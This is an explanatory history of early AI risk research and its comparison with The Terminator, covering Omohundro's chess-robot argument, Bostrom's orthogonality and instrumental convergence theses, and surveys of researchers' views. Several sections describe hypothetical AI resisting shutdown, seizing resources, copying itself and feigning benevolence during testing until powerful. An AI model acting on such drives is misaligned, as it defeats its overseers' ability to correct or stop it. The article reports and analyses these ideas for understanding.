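# How science-fiction associations affected the reputation of early AI risk research

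## What was early AI risk research, and why was it compared with films?

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might cause catastrophe, especially by acting outside human control. Between about 2000 and 2016, before AI safety became an accepted topic at machine learning conferences, a small circle of philosophers, programmers and physicists did most of the work. They wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain. No such machine existed, so their case rested on reasoning about how one would behave. This reasoning reminded many people of James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity.

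### Who worked on it

The oldest of the organisations is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's own account, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to see that getting such an AI to share humane values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, now called alignment. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a short public statement of the institute's case, described the institute as still too small to carry out the research it proposed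 and invited outsiders to join in.

Three other centres followed. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the Oxford and Cambridge centres studied several besides AI. In 2014 Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three others set up the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area.

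A few academics and independent scientists outside these bodies also worked on the question. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote two papers that the others often cited, and the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis in 2010. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, described Yudkowsky's proposal for "Friendly AI", as Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* noted by January 2013. The term means an AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself.

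### The argument

The simplest version concerns a chess robot, an example Omohundro (2009) picked because it sounds harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* is the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might be wishing for a talk about chess machines instead. Omohundro replied that, unless designed very carefully, a sufficiently powerful chess machine would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other computers and try to steal resources.

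He started by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and whatever the technology inside. The definition leaves out feelings and consciousness. Suppose a robot's goal is to win chess games, and it can expect to win *N* more games if it stays on and none if someone turns it off. Letting the operator reach the switch scores 0, while resisting, with probability *p* of success, scores *p* × *N*. Resisting scores higher for any *p* above zero, unless the resistance itself reduces the number of games the robot wins. This calculation doesn't involve any fear of death. It does assume that the robot can foresee the effect of the switch and that its goal gives no weight to obeying the operator.

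Similar reasoning gives other intermediate aims. More computing power, energy and matter help with almost any project, so a capable system has reason to acquire them. It also has reason to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, and to protect its goal from alteration, because a future version with a different goal would work against the present one. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this last point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want to kill people now. They drew the hopeful conclusion that an AI that starts out benevolent should choose to stay benevolent. By the same reasoning, an AI with a bad goal would keep that goal.

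In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any final goal could, in principle, go together with almost any degree of intelligence. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers the objection that a machine clever enough to do all this would also be wise enough to see that it shouldn't. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which he argued can serve the goal of counting grains of sand as well as it serves human welfare. He claimed only that such combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily build in a particular goal, though he thought simple goals would be easier to build in than human values.

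Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, was that agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, which generalised Omohundro's list. Even a modest goal is less safe than it seems. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, and then to check the checks, as long as it valued extra certainty at all and valued nothing else more. But Bostrom qualified this thesis too. Expansion may not be worth the effort for a system that has no easy way to acquire resources, and the presence of rivals of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways he said nobody yet understood well.

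Together, the two theses imply that a powerful system pursuing some unrelated goal would have reasons to harm people even if it bore them no ill will, because people use energy, occupy land and might switch it off. When Yudkowsky put a numbered version of the case to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which step he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first step too full of jargon to judge.

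The rest of the argument concerns how fast machine intelligence would improve. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each improvement making the next one easier. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that returns might instead diminish, since the easiest improvements come first, but they still expected a fast rise. If software was the bottleneck, plenty of hardware would already be available when the right program was written. Humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, might also well be the least intelligent species that could. This half of the case is more speculative, and the shutdown argument doesn't depend on it, but it adds urgency because a slow rise would leave people time to notice and correct mistakes.

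Yudkowsky and colleagues said they did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that concern about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into one long argument. Bostrom argued that the first system to far exceed human ability might gain enough of a lead to shape the future alone, and that by default it would not share our goals. Good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of safety, he argued, because a system too weak to resist its makers has reason to cooperate until it is strong. He also warned that a system could carry out a safe-sounding goal literally, with disastrous results. He concluded that people need to work out how to control such a system before anyone builds one, since there may be no second attempt. The BBC's *How 1984's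 The Terminator predicted our AI fears* credits the book with popularising the idea of existential risk from AI that does not share human values. Prominent researchers soon took public positions on it.

### The film beside the argument

In *The Terminator* the United States hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. By 2029 the humans are close to winning, so Skynet sends a robot assassin, the T-800, back to 1984 to kill the mother of their future leader. Most of the film is a chase. According to the BBC, the word "Skynet" comes up only twice, and nearly everything in the film about AI is in one short speech by the soldier Kyle Reese. *Terminator 2* (1991) added some detail.

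| | The first two films | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skynet is "a new order of intelligence" | AI greatly exceeds human ability |
| Loss of control | Operators try to pull the plug; Skynet fights back | AI has reason to prevent shutdown |
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat | Any goal that people stand in the way of |
| Consciousness | Skynet "becomes self-aware" | Not required |
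| Bodies | Humanoid robots do the killing | Not required |
| Contest | Decades of war, which humans nearly win | Perhaps no contest at all |
| Time travel | Drives the plot | None |

The motive row needs some care, because hatred is the difference that AI risk researchers stressed most. Yudkowsky and colleagues headed a section of their 2010 statement "Indifference, Not Malice" and dismissed as science fiction the idea of robots rebelling out of resentment at their low status. That description fits plenty of fiction, but it fits Skynet poorly. The pseudonymous EA Forum writer skluug found no hatred in the films' dialogue: in Reese's speech Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the sequel it strikes when its operators panic and try to disconnect it. The BBC reads the two films as giving different motives, an overextended defence program in the first and self-interest in the second. Either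 way, a machine that attacks people with missiles because they might switch it off has a motive close to that of Omohundro's chess robot.

The argument differs from the films in three other, clearer ways. It doesn't depend on the machine being conscious, whereas in the sequel everything goes wrong when Skynet becomes self-aware. Skynet is also a weapons system from the start, while the argument is meant to hold for a machine that plays chess or makes paperclips. Finally, the film shows a war that people can fight, but Yudkowsky and colleagues expected an unsafe AI to imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, which would leave people little chance to resist.

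### Why the comparison came so easily

Stories about artificial beings threatening humanity long predate AI risk research. The Daily Dot traces the idea back to *Frankenstein* (1818), whose inventor fears that his creature's offspring might threaten human existence. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921, depicts a robot uprising. Isaac Asimov wrote his three laws of robotics in 1942 in response to the popularity of lethal robots in fiction. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer blackmails humanity with nuclear weapons, and in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL turns on a crew that is discussing whether to disconnect it.

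Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) describes how *The Terminator* drew on HAL and on anxiety about the spread of computers since the 1970s. The film gave the old idea a recognisable image, and picture editors still use the T-800's metal skull to illustrate articles about AI. Bostrom has admitted that his wife teases him about "the Terminator and the robot army".

AI research and science fiction also influenced each other. Stanley Kubrick hired Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as a field, as a consultant on *2001*, and also consulted Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion underlies the risk argument. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction novels. His 1993 essay spread the phrase "technological singularity" for the upheaval that smarter-than-human machines would bring.

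The early institutions did little to distance themselves from that background. None of the four was part of a computer science department. Bostrom's institute belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, and Yudkowsky never attended college. Both men had been active in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky circulated his early writing on mailing lists for "Extropians" and "Singularitarians", as the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. One of Yudkowsky's papers from 2000 was titled *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

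The Singularity Institute's name and its annual Singularity Summit led outsiders to associate its work with predictions of a singularity. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting a singularity. Horgan later decided that Yudkowsky was not a follower of Kurzweil or anyone else.

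The writing itself also contributed to the comparison with films. Omohundro said the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Yudkowsky and colleagues promised analysis instead of storytelling, and a paragraph later described superintelligent AIs harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Bostrom's paper is mostly sober philosophy, but it extends its argument about resource acquisition to self-replicating probes that colonise the reachable universe. Each step may follow from the one before, but a reader who saw only the last step could understandably think of films.

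### Reasoning from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" for the fallacy of drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story. He introduced the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and expanded on it in an essay that MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* dates to 16 October 2007.

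Besides noting that stories are false, he complained that a novelist has to choose a single path and fill it with detail, whereas a forecaster can give one outcome 60 per cent and another 40, or say "I don't know". The choice of path is also biased towards what entertains. Bostrom had remarked in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, however likely that might be, because they would be no fun to watch.

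Yudkowsky used the idea of information to explain the problem with starting from a film. As an illustration, he treated something as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility among 2 to the power of 100. Nearly all the work of reasoning goes into finding enough evidence to single out such a possibility for attention, and a person who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that work. People can do this without believing the film, because they treat it as a sort of historical precedent and ask whether the same thing will happen again.

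The warning applies to people who believe in AI risk as much as to those who don't. Yudkowsky admitted that he once defended a claim about brain-computer interfaces by arguing about the injuries of a character in one of Vinge's novels, before he noticed that the character was fictional. It is a mistake to treat Skynet's war in *The Terminator* as evidence that real machines will turn on people, and a similar mistake to dismiss the argument for AI risk because it resembles the film. Studios would probably have made films about murderous computers whether or not real ones would be dangerous, so the films' existence should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Skluug would give the films slightly more weight, because people write such stories when the premises are plausible: machines may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. If so, the premises need examining,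 which can be done without the films.

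## How did AI researchers regard the subject before 2014?

Before *Superintelligence* came out, hardly anyone had asked AI researchers what they thought about machines escaping human control. The main evidence is a panel report from 2009, a series of email interviews from 2011 onwards and a survey from 2012–13. Each covered different people and has its own weaknesses.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints results from two older polls. In one, from 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie didn't record how many answered, but some people in or near the field were evidently concerned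 at that time.

By 2006 human-level AI looked remote. At a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 attendees predicted when, if ever, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said never. People who expect no such machine in their lifetimes have little reason to worry about controlling one, but the reprinted results don't cover risk, and "every aspect" is a demanding standard.

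### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell, who later gave his own account of why his colleagues' opinions shifted. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs and other well-known mainstream researchers such as Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich.

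They talked by email and phone for several months. Nineteen of them, including Ng and Dietterich but apparently not Etzioni, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

Horvitz wanted the panel partly because of what people outside the field were saying. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he complained that "technologists are replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. He felt AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement. Some panelists also thought non-experts had created a sense of urgency, and the chairs cited a book and a forthcoming film, both called *The Singularity Is Near*.

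The chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They wrote that one subgroup had examined the fears "expressed by lay people" and popularised by decades of science fiction. They described two extremes of popular opinion, Kurzweil's utopia and a fear of intelligent machines "fueled by popular novels and movies". The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the report names only Kurzweil and Asimov from this area. It doesn't mention Omohundro, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or indicate that anyone had argued for the risk on grounds unrelated to films.

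In their interim report, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. A subgroup proposed telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The report doesn't give that explanation, and the closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists openly found their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

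The panel's members still agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish its possible forms and estimate how likely each one was. AI risk researchers could have supported both proposals, although the verification work was meant for complex software in general.

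The panel was more comfortable with near-term dangers. Its other two subgroups considered privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability and machines that fake emotion. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about intelligent machines, were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

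The panel is a limited measure of opinion. AAAI's president commissioned it, the chairs reported no votes, and "overall skepticism" could describe anything from near-unanimity to a modest majority. The chairs' report was also an interim one.

At least one member, David McAllester, the head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, disagreed with the wording. A user of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, emailed him to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its reasons. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". The user posted the reply on LessWrong with McAllester's permission.

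McAllester's opinion was already known by then. In *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post from the week after the newspaper story, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that McAllester expected a computer to improve itself repeatedly. McAllester thought this could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. His dissent was about likelihood more than danger, since he told the LessWrong user that he was trying his hardest to bring about such self-improvement.

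Fortnow himself thought it would never happen, because people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that no computer could match. He thought the newspaper's front-page story read a bit like bad science fiction, even though it described a meeting of people he knew and respected. Horvitz told an interviewer that he had "mixed feelings", but said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own.

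### What experts wrote to Alexander Kruel

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, asked researchers about AI risk individually. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the published interviews to 2011–2013. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts and suggests he probably finished in 2012.

Kruel had no formal sampling method. He wrote to researchers with many citations or a good reputation, to those he found by searching for certain technical terms, and to people others suggested. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, who never replied. Several others declined, including one who was "a roboticist and not a futurist" and one who said he might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar".

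In the early rounds, Kruel asked for the probability that "badly done AI" would cause human extinction. He meant a self-modifying AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do) that nobody had proved safe. As far as AI Impacts could tell, most respondents found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, known for his work on representing knowledge in computers, wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin of the University of Maryland put the probability at 0.1 per cent, Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories at under 1 per cent, and Peter Gacs at near 1 per cent.

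Several replies to Kruel's questions mentioned films, although the questions themselves did not. William Uther didn't think "'Terminator' style machines run amok" a very likely scenario and twice referred to Skynet. Hayes brought up HAL, whose nervous breakdown he called bad engineering. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than a self-aware AI of the kind shown in the movies. One expert, whom Kruel left anonymous, thought speculation about the timing and impact of AI was best left to science fiction writers.

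So some of these researchers were rejecting a claim that AI risk researchers didn't make. Hayes argued that a machine would have no emotional attitude to people, friendly or unfriendly, and no lust for power unless somebody built it in. But Omohundro's chess robot has no emotions and would still resist being switched off. Uther said that an off switch was easy to build and would solve most "'Skynet' style problems", but he didn't consider whether a machine might have a reason to stop people from using the switch.

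Some AI researchers also had better objections, which concerned what kind of machine people would build and had nothing to do with films. Uther pointed out that most researchers were building tools that work out how to do a given task, "not artificial self-motivation". Hayes imagined a superintelligent system that just answers questions, like an unworldly scientist who only wants to be left alone to think. If the first powerful systems, like this one, had no lasting goal of their own, much of Omohundro's reasoning would not apply to them.

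Uther also came close to the concern he thought he was dismissing. He expected trouble with AI to be less like *The Terminator* and more like the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water because he can't make it stop. Bostrom's paperclip counter has much the same fault. Uther worried less about such cases because the AI would not be trying to hurt anyone, whereas Bostrom thought it could do great harm without trying to. A LessWrong reader suggested that Kruel tell experts in his emails that the apprentice was the better analogy, so that fewer would reply that *The Terminator* is fiction.

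Two of the respondents who knew most about AGI objected instead to demanding proof that AI would be friendly. Kruel had asked whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly" before building it. Pei Wang, who was himself trying to build general-purpose AI, compared this to asking parents to prove that their children will be ethical before having them. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, compared it to proving from a person's DNA that they will never sin. Both gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2030, so their objection did not depend on capable machines being far away.

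### Low risk and near dates

Kruel also asked researchers when they thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. It seems odd that a group which mostly dismissed the danger expected such AI so soon.

Part of the explanation is that the dates and the strongest dismissals came from different people. Only 20 of the 37 gave a full set of dates. Hayes rejected the idea of "human-level" intelligence, and Uther thought the question poorly specified. Bentley gave no years, and neither did Paul Cohen, who rated the chance of extinction "near zero". The medians exclude all four. AI Impacts classified 10 of the 27 respondents with usable predictions as AGI researchers, a far higher share than in AI as a whole. People who devote their careers to general AI are likely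 to think it achievable fairly soon.

Sampling can't explain everything, though, because some people gave both near dates and low risks. Rohrer put the even-odds date at 2052 and the risk of extinction below 1 per cent. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, used his own standard, machines that can do about 80 per cent of human jobs as well as people or better, and gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Once that happened, he thought there was a 90 per cent chance that machines would improve themselves to superhuman level within five years. Yet he put the risk of extinction from badly done AI this century at 0.01 per cent.

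LessWrong readers found these figures hard to reconcile. Nilsson may have pictured machines that do jobs for people, which needn't have goals that conflict with anyone's. He still took the subject seriously. He called the forum's goals "extremely important" and thought that spending on making AI safe should increase a little straight away and "vastly" as AGI came closer. People like him expected powerful AI within decades but doubted that it would turn out to be uncontrollable, so their disagreement with AI risk researchers was not mainly about timing.

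A researcher could also give a low probability without dismissing the risk. About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 70 million expected deaths. The question assumed that someone had already built the badly made system, so the overall figure would be lower, but a respondent who wrote "near 1%" had not called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer, a specialist in natural language, was more pessimistic than most AI risk researchers. He was certain that humans would lose their dominance and said they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them around.

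### The argument over Kruel's letters

Some people who shared the concern about AI were unhappy with Kruel's letters to researchers. One LessWrong member complained that Kruel didn't understand the Singularity Institute's actual claims and wrote "in a style that looks crankish". The critic could hardly think of a better way to prejudice researchers than "a wacky letter" full of absurd-sounding claims with no coherent structure. Another reader feared that the letters would mainly make the next researcher less willing to listen to serious arguments about AI risk.

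Kruel thought this unfair. He had asked for feedback before writing to anyone and had kept improving the questions. He had emailed the Singularity Institute for advice on replies, and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had listed the interviews among useful things volunteers could do. Kruel had never claimed to represent the institute. He also argued that nobody could put such questions to large numbers of experts without sounding slightly odd.

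Critics of the first version of Kruel's question had a point. It asked for P(human extinction | badly done AI) and defined badly done AI as AGI that is "not provably non-dangerous". Only a small group used such terms, and respondents could reply that nothing is provably safe. Kruel later dropped "provably friendly" and asked how important it was to research the risks. He also replaced "human-level", and readers thought the answers improved. But some respondents may have thought of Skynet however he worded the question.

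One respondent already knew LessWrong and Yudkowsky's work, and was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips. Some critics on the forum assumed that the experts would be more worried if they had read Omohundro. Kruel had read him and found the argument unconvincing and nearly circular, because its premise was a machine that pushes its goal to extremes and its conclusion was that such a machine would be dangerous.

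The forum's readers also did some harm. Kruel published the answers where anyone could comment, and readers criticized them in detail. One remark passed back to the forum was "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." For a researcher with no prior interest in AI risk, this was a poor introduction to the people who studied it.

### A survey that avoided the usual words

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, designed a questionnaire with him to find out how opinion on superintelligence was distributed. They noted that "in some quarters" people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. They avoided the terms "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence" because these would associate the questions with certain groups or opinions. They wrote that "human-level intelligence" also generates resistance. They instead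 invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as a machine able to match or beat a typical person in most professions.

They sent the questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The table gives each group's median date for a 50 per cent chance of such a machine. It also gives the average probability that the machine, once it exists, would have an "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity. "Extremely bad" was defined in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe.

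| Group | Replies | Even-odds date | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

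People are most likely to quote the bottom row, but it is the least informative about mainstream researchers, because about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. These people knew who was asking and answered at much higher rates. The AGI attendees alone supplied 42 per cent of the replies and were the most worried about catastrophe. The 29 highly cited authors and the Greek researchers, all of whom had published in the field, are a better guide to the mainstream.

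Even those two groups were not generally dismissive. The highly cited authors gave an average probability of 8 per cent to an existential catastrophe and 21 per cent to a bad outcome of either kind. They also thought it as likely as not that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. Differences in method may explain some of the contrast with the 2009 panel. The panel's chairs were summarising a discussion for publication, whereas respondents to the questionnaire gave numerical answers anonymously, so they could register a small worry without defending it to colleagues.

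The 8 per cent is an average of 29 answers, so it does not show how much respondents differed. It would have been about the same if 26 people had answered zero and three had answered 80 per cent. Respondents also had to assume that the machine would exist, so the figure does not reflect any doubts about whether anyone could build it.

The dates also have a weakness, because the averages exclude anyone who ticked "never". This left out only seven people for the 50 per cent date, but 28, about one in six, for the 90 per cent date. The answers weren't entirely consistent either. Nearly 18 per cent of respondents agreed that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, yet only two people ticked "never" when asked when there would be a 10 per cent chance of one.

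The larger worry is that many sceptics may have declined to answer, in which case the survey would overstate how seriously the field took the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures.

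Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether people who hadn't replied to their survey expected high-level machine intelligence later than those who had. They picked 28 of these people, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the highly cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Only three did. Those three did not expect it unusually late, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The check couldn't have found much, since the other 25 still refused. Surveys of conference authors from 2016 on reached far more people.

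The survey paper's stated aim was to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions, and it includes a caution to take the results with some grains of salt. Still, the results show that some highly cited researchers were willing to estimate a date for human-level AI and a probability above zero for catastrophe, at least in private and when the questions avoided certain words.

### How disreputable were "AGI" and "the singularity"?

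Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence", among others. They said its users were a small minority who thought the time had come to pursue general AI directly. Most AI research was on specific problems, and the original goal of a thinking machine had become only a long-term guiding idea. Even enthusiasts such as Goertzel accepted this. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), a paper about his own attempt to build "real AI", meaning programs with general intelligence and self-awareness, he described it as "still basically the stuff of science fiction".

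In about 2002, Ben Goertzel was planning a book on the old dream of machines that could do many different things. Most systems at the time did only one, such as playing poker or reading text aloud. Shane Legg, who had worked with Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, but neither Legg nor Goertzel knew about the paper.

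The name AGI didn't make the idea respectable. Shane Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Hannah Fry, the presenter of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), recalled a time when AGI was, "in his words, the lunatic fringe".

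Legg, one of Kruel's interviewees, gave human-level AI an even chance by 2028. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, had thought he was "pretty crazy" to predict this. He said so after both men had come round to his view, which may have made their earlier doubts stand out more in his memory. His forecast wasn't far from other people's. The median for Kruel's respondents was only seven years later, and the median for the highly cited authors was 22 years later. Legg may have stood out less for the date he gave than for his willingness to say it openly and plan a career around it.

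Mainstream AI researchers left some room for the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and describes AGI as "a controversial topic back then". General AI had roughly the standing of a workshop topic, which researchers could discuss at a major conference but outside its main programme.

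In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to explain the idea's poor reputation among academics. He thought that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers should have been very interested in an intelligence explosion but had mostly ignored it. The discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He called academics' resistance "a shame" and guessed that "perhaps the highly speculative flavor" of the idea had put them off, but he had no survey or interviews to support this. He also listed exceptions, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana and Stanford in 1999 and 2000.

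Chalmers tried to present the subject without its science-fiction flavour. He set out the argument in numbered premises, moving from AI as intelligent as an average person, to AI more intelligent than any person, to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step, while enthusiasts allowed decades, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years. One listener at a talk he gave on the subject was unimpressed and complained that he had refused to define his three levels of AI, although the published paper does define them.

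## What did prominent researchers say in public from 2014 to 2017?

AI researchers' best-known remarks about catastrophic risk were replies to famous people outside the field. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in summer 2014. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and compared it to a demon. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". By December the book and the two men's comments had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

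Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, sided with Musk on Reddit in January 2015. His comment, which *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I* quotes in full, was fairly mild. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, and thought their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern" a few decades after that.

Some of the press coverage was closer to a film plot. Markoff's New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015) began with two new films about robots, then described Musk, Hawking and Gates as alarmed by "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". Gates had not mentioned self-awareness or machines wanting to do harm.

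Journalists who asked AI researchers for a response were often asking about the film version of the risk, in which machines become conscious and turn on people. Some of the researchers' replies apply to the core argument, that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to resist shutdown, but others apply only to the film version.

Researchers could dismiss the coverage and still support some work on the subject. Korbonits (2015) pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni, three of the researchers whose remarks follow, all signed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter calling for research on making AI beneficial.

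### Too far off

Andrew Ng made the most famous version of this claim. He had sat on the 2009 panel and founded Google Brain, which worked on deep learning. This technique, which trains many-layered neural networks, was behind most of AI's recent progress. By February 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. That month, in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

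The rest of his answer was more careful. He said that a colonised Mars might have a serious population problem hundreds of years from now, with people dying of pollution, and that someone would have to deal with it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Some AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he didn't know how to do useful work on anything so distant. He argued that human-level AI needed quite different algorithms, pointing out that translation systems had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did.

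In 2016 Ng made the comparison without some of these qualifications. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he wrote of Mars that "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity and said nothing about later centuries. On 9 March, the day after Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol for the first time, he used the comparison again at a conference in San Francisco. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he admitted there that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not "object to people starting committees to study this", but he didn't want to be on one. He was still using the comparison in March 2017, when he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might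 take hundreds or thousands of years.

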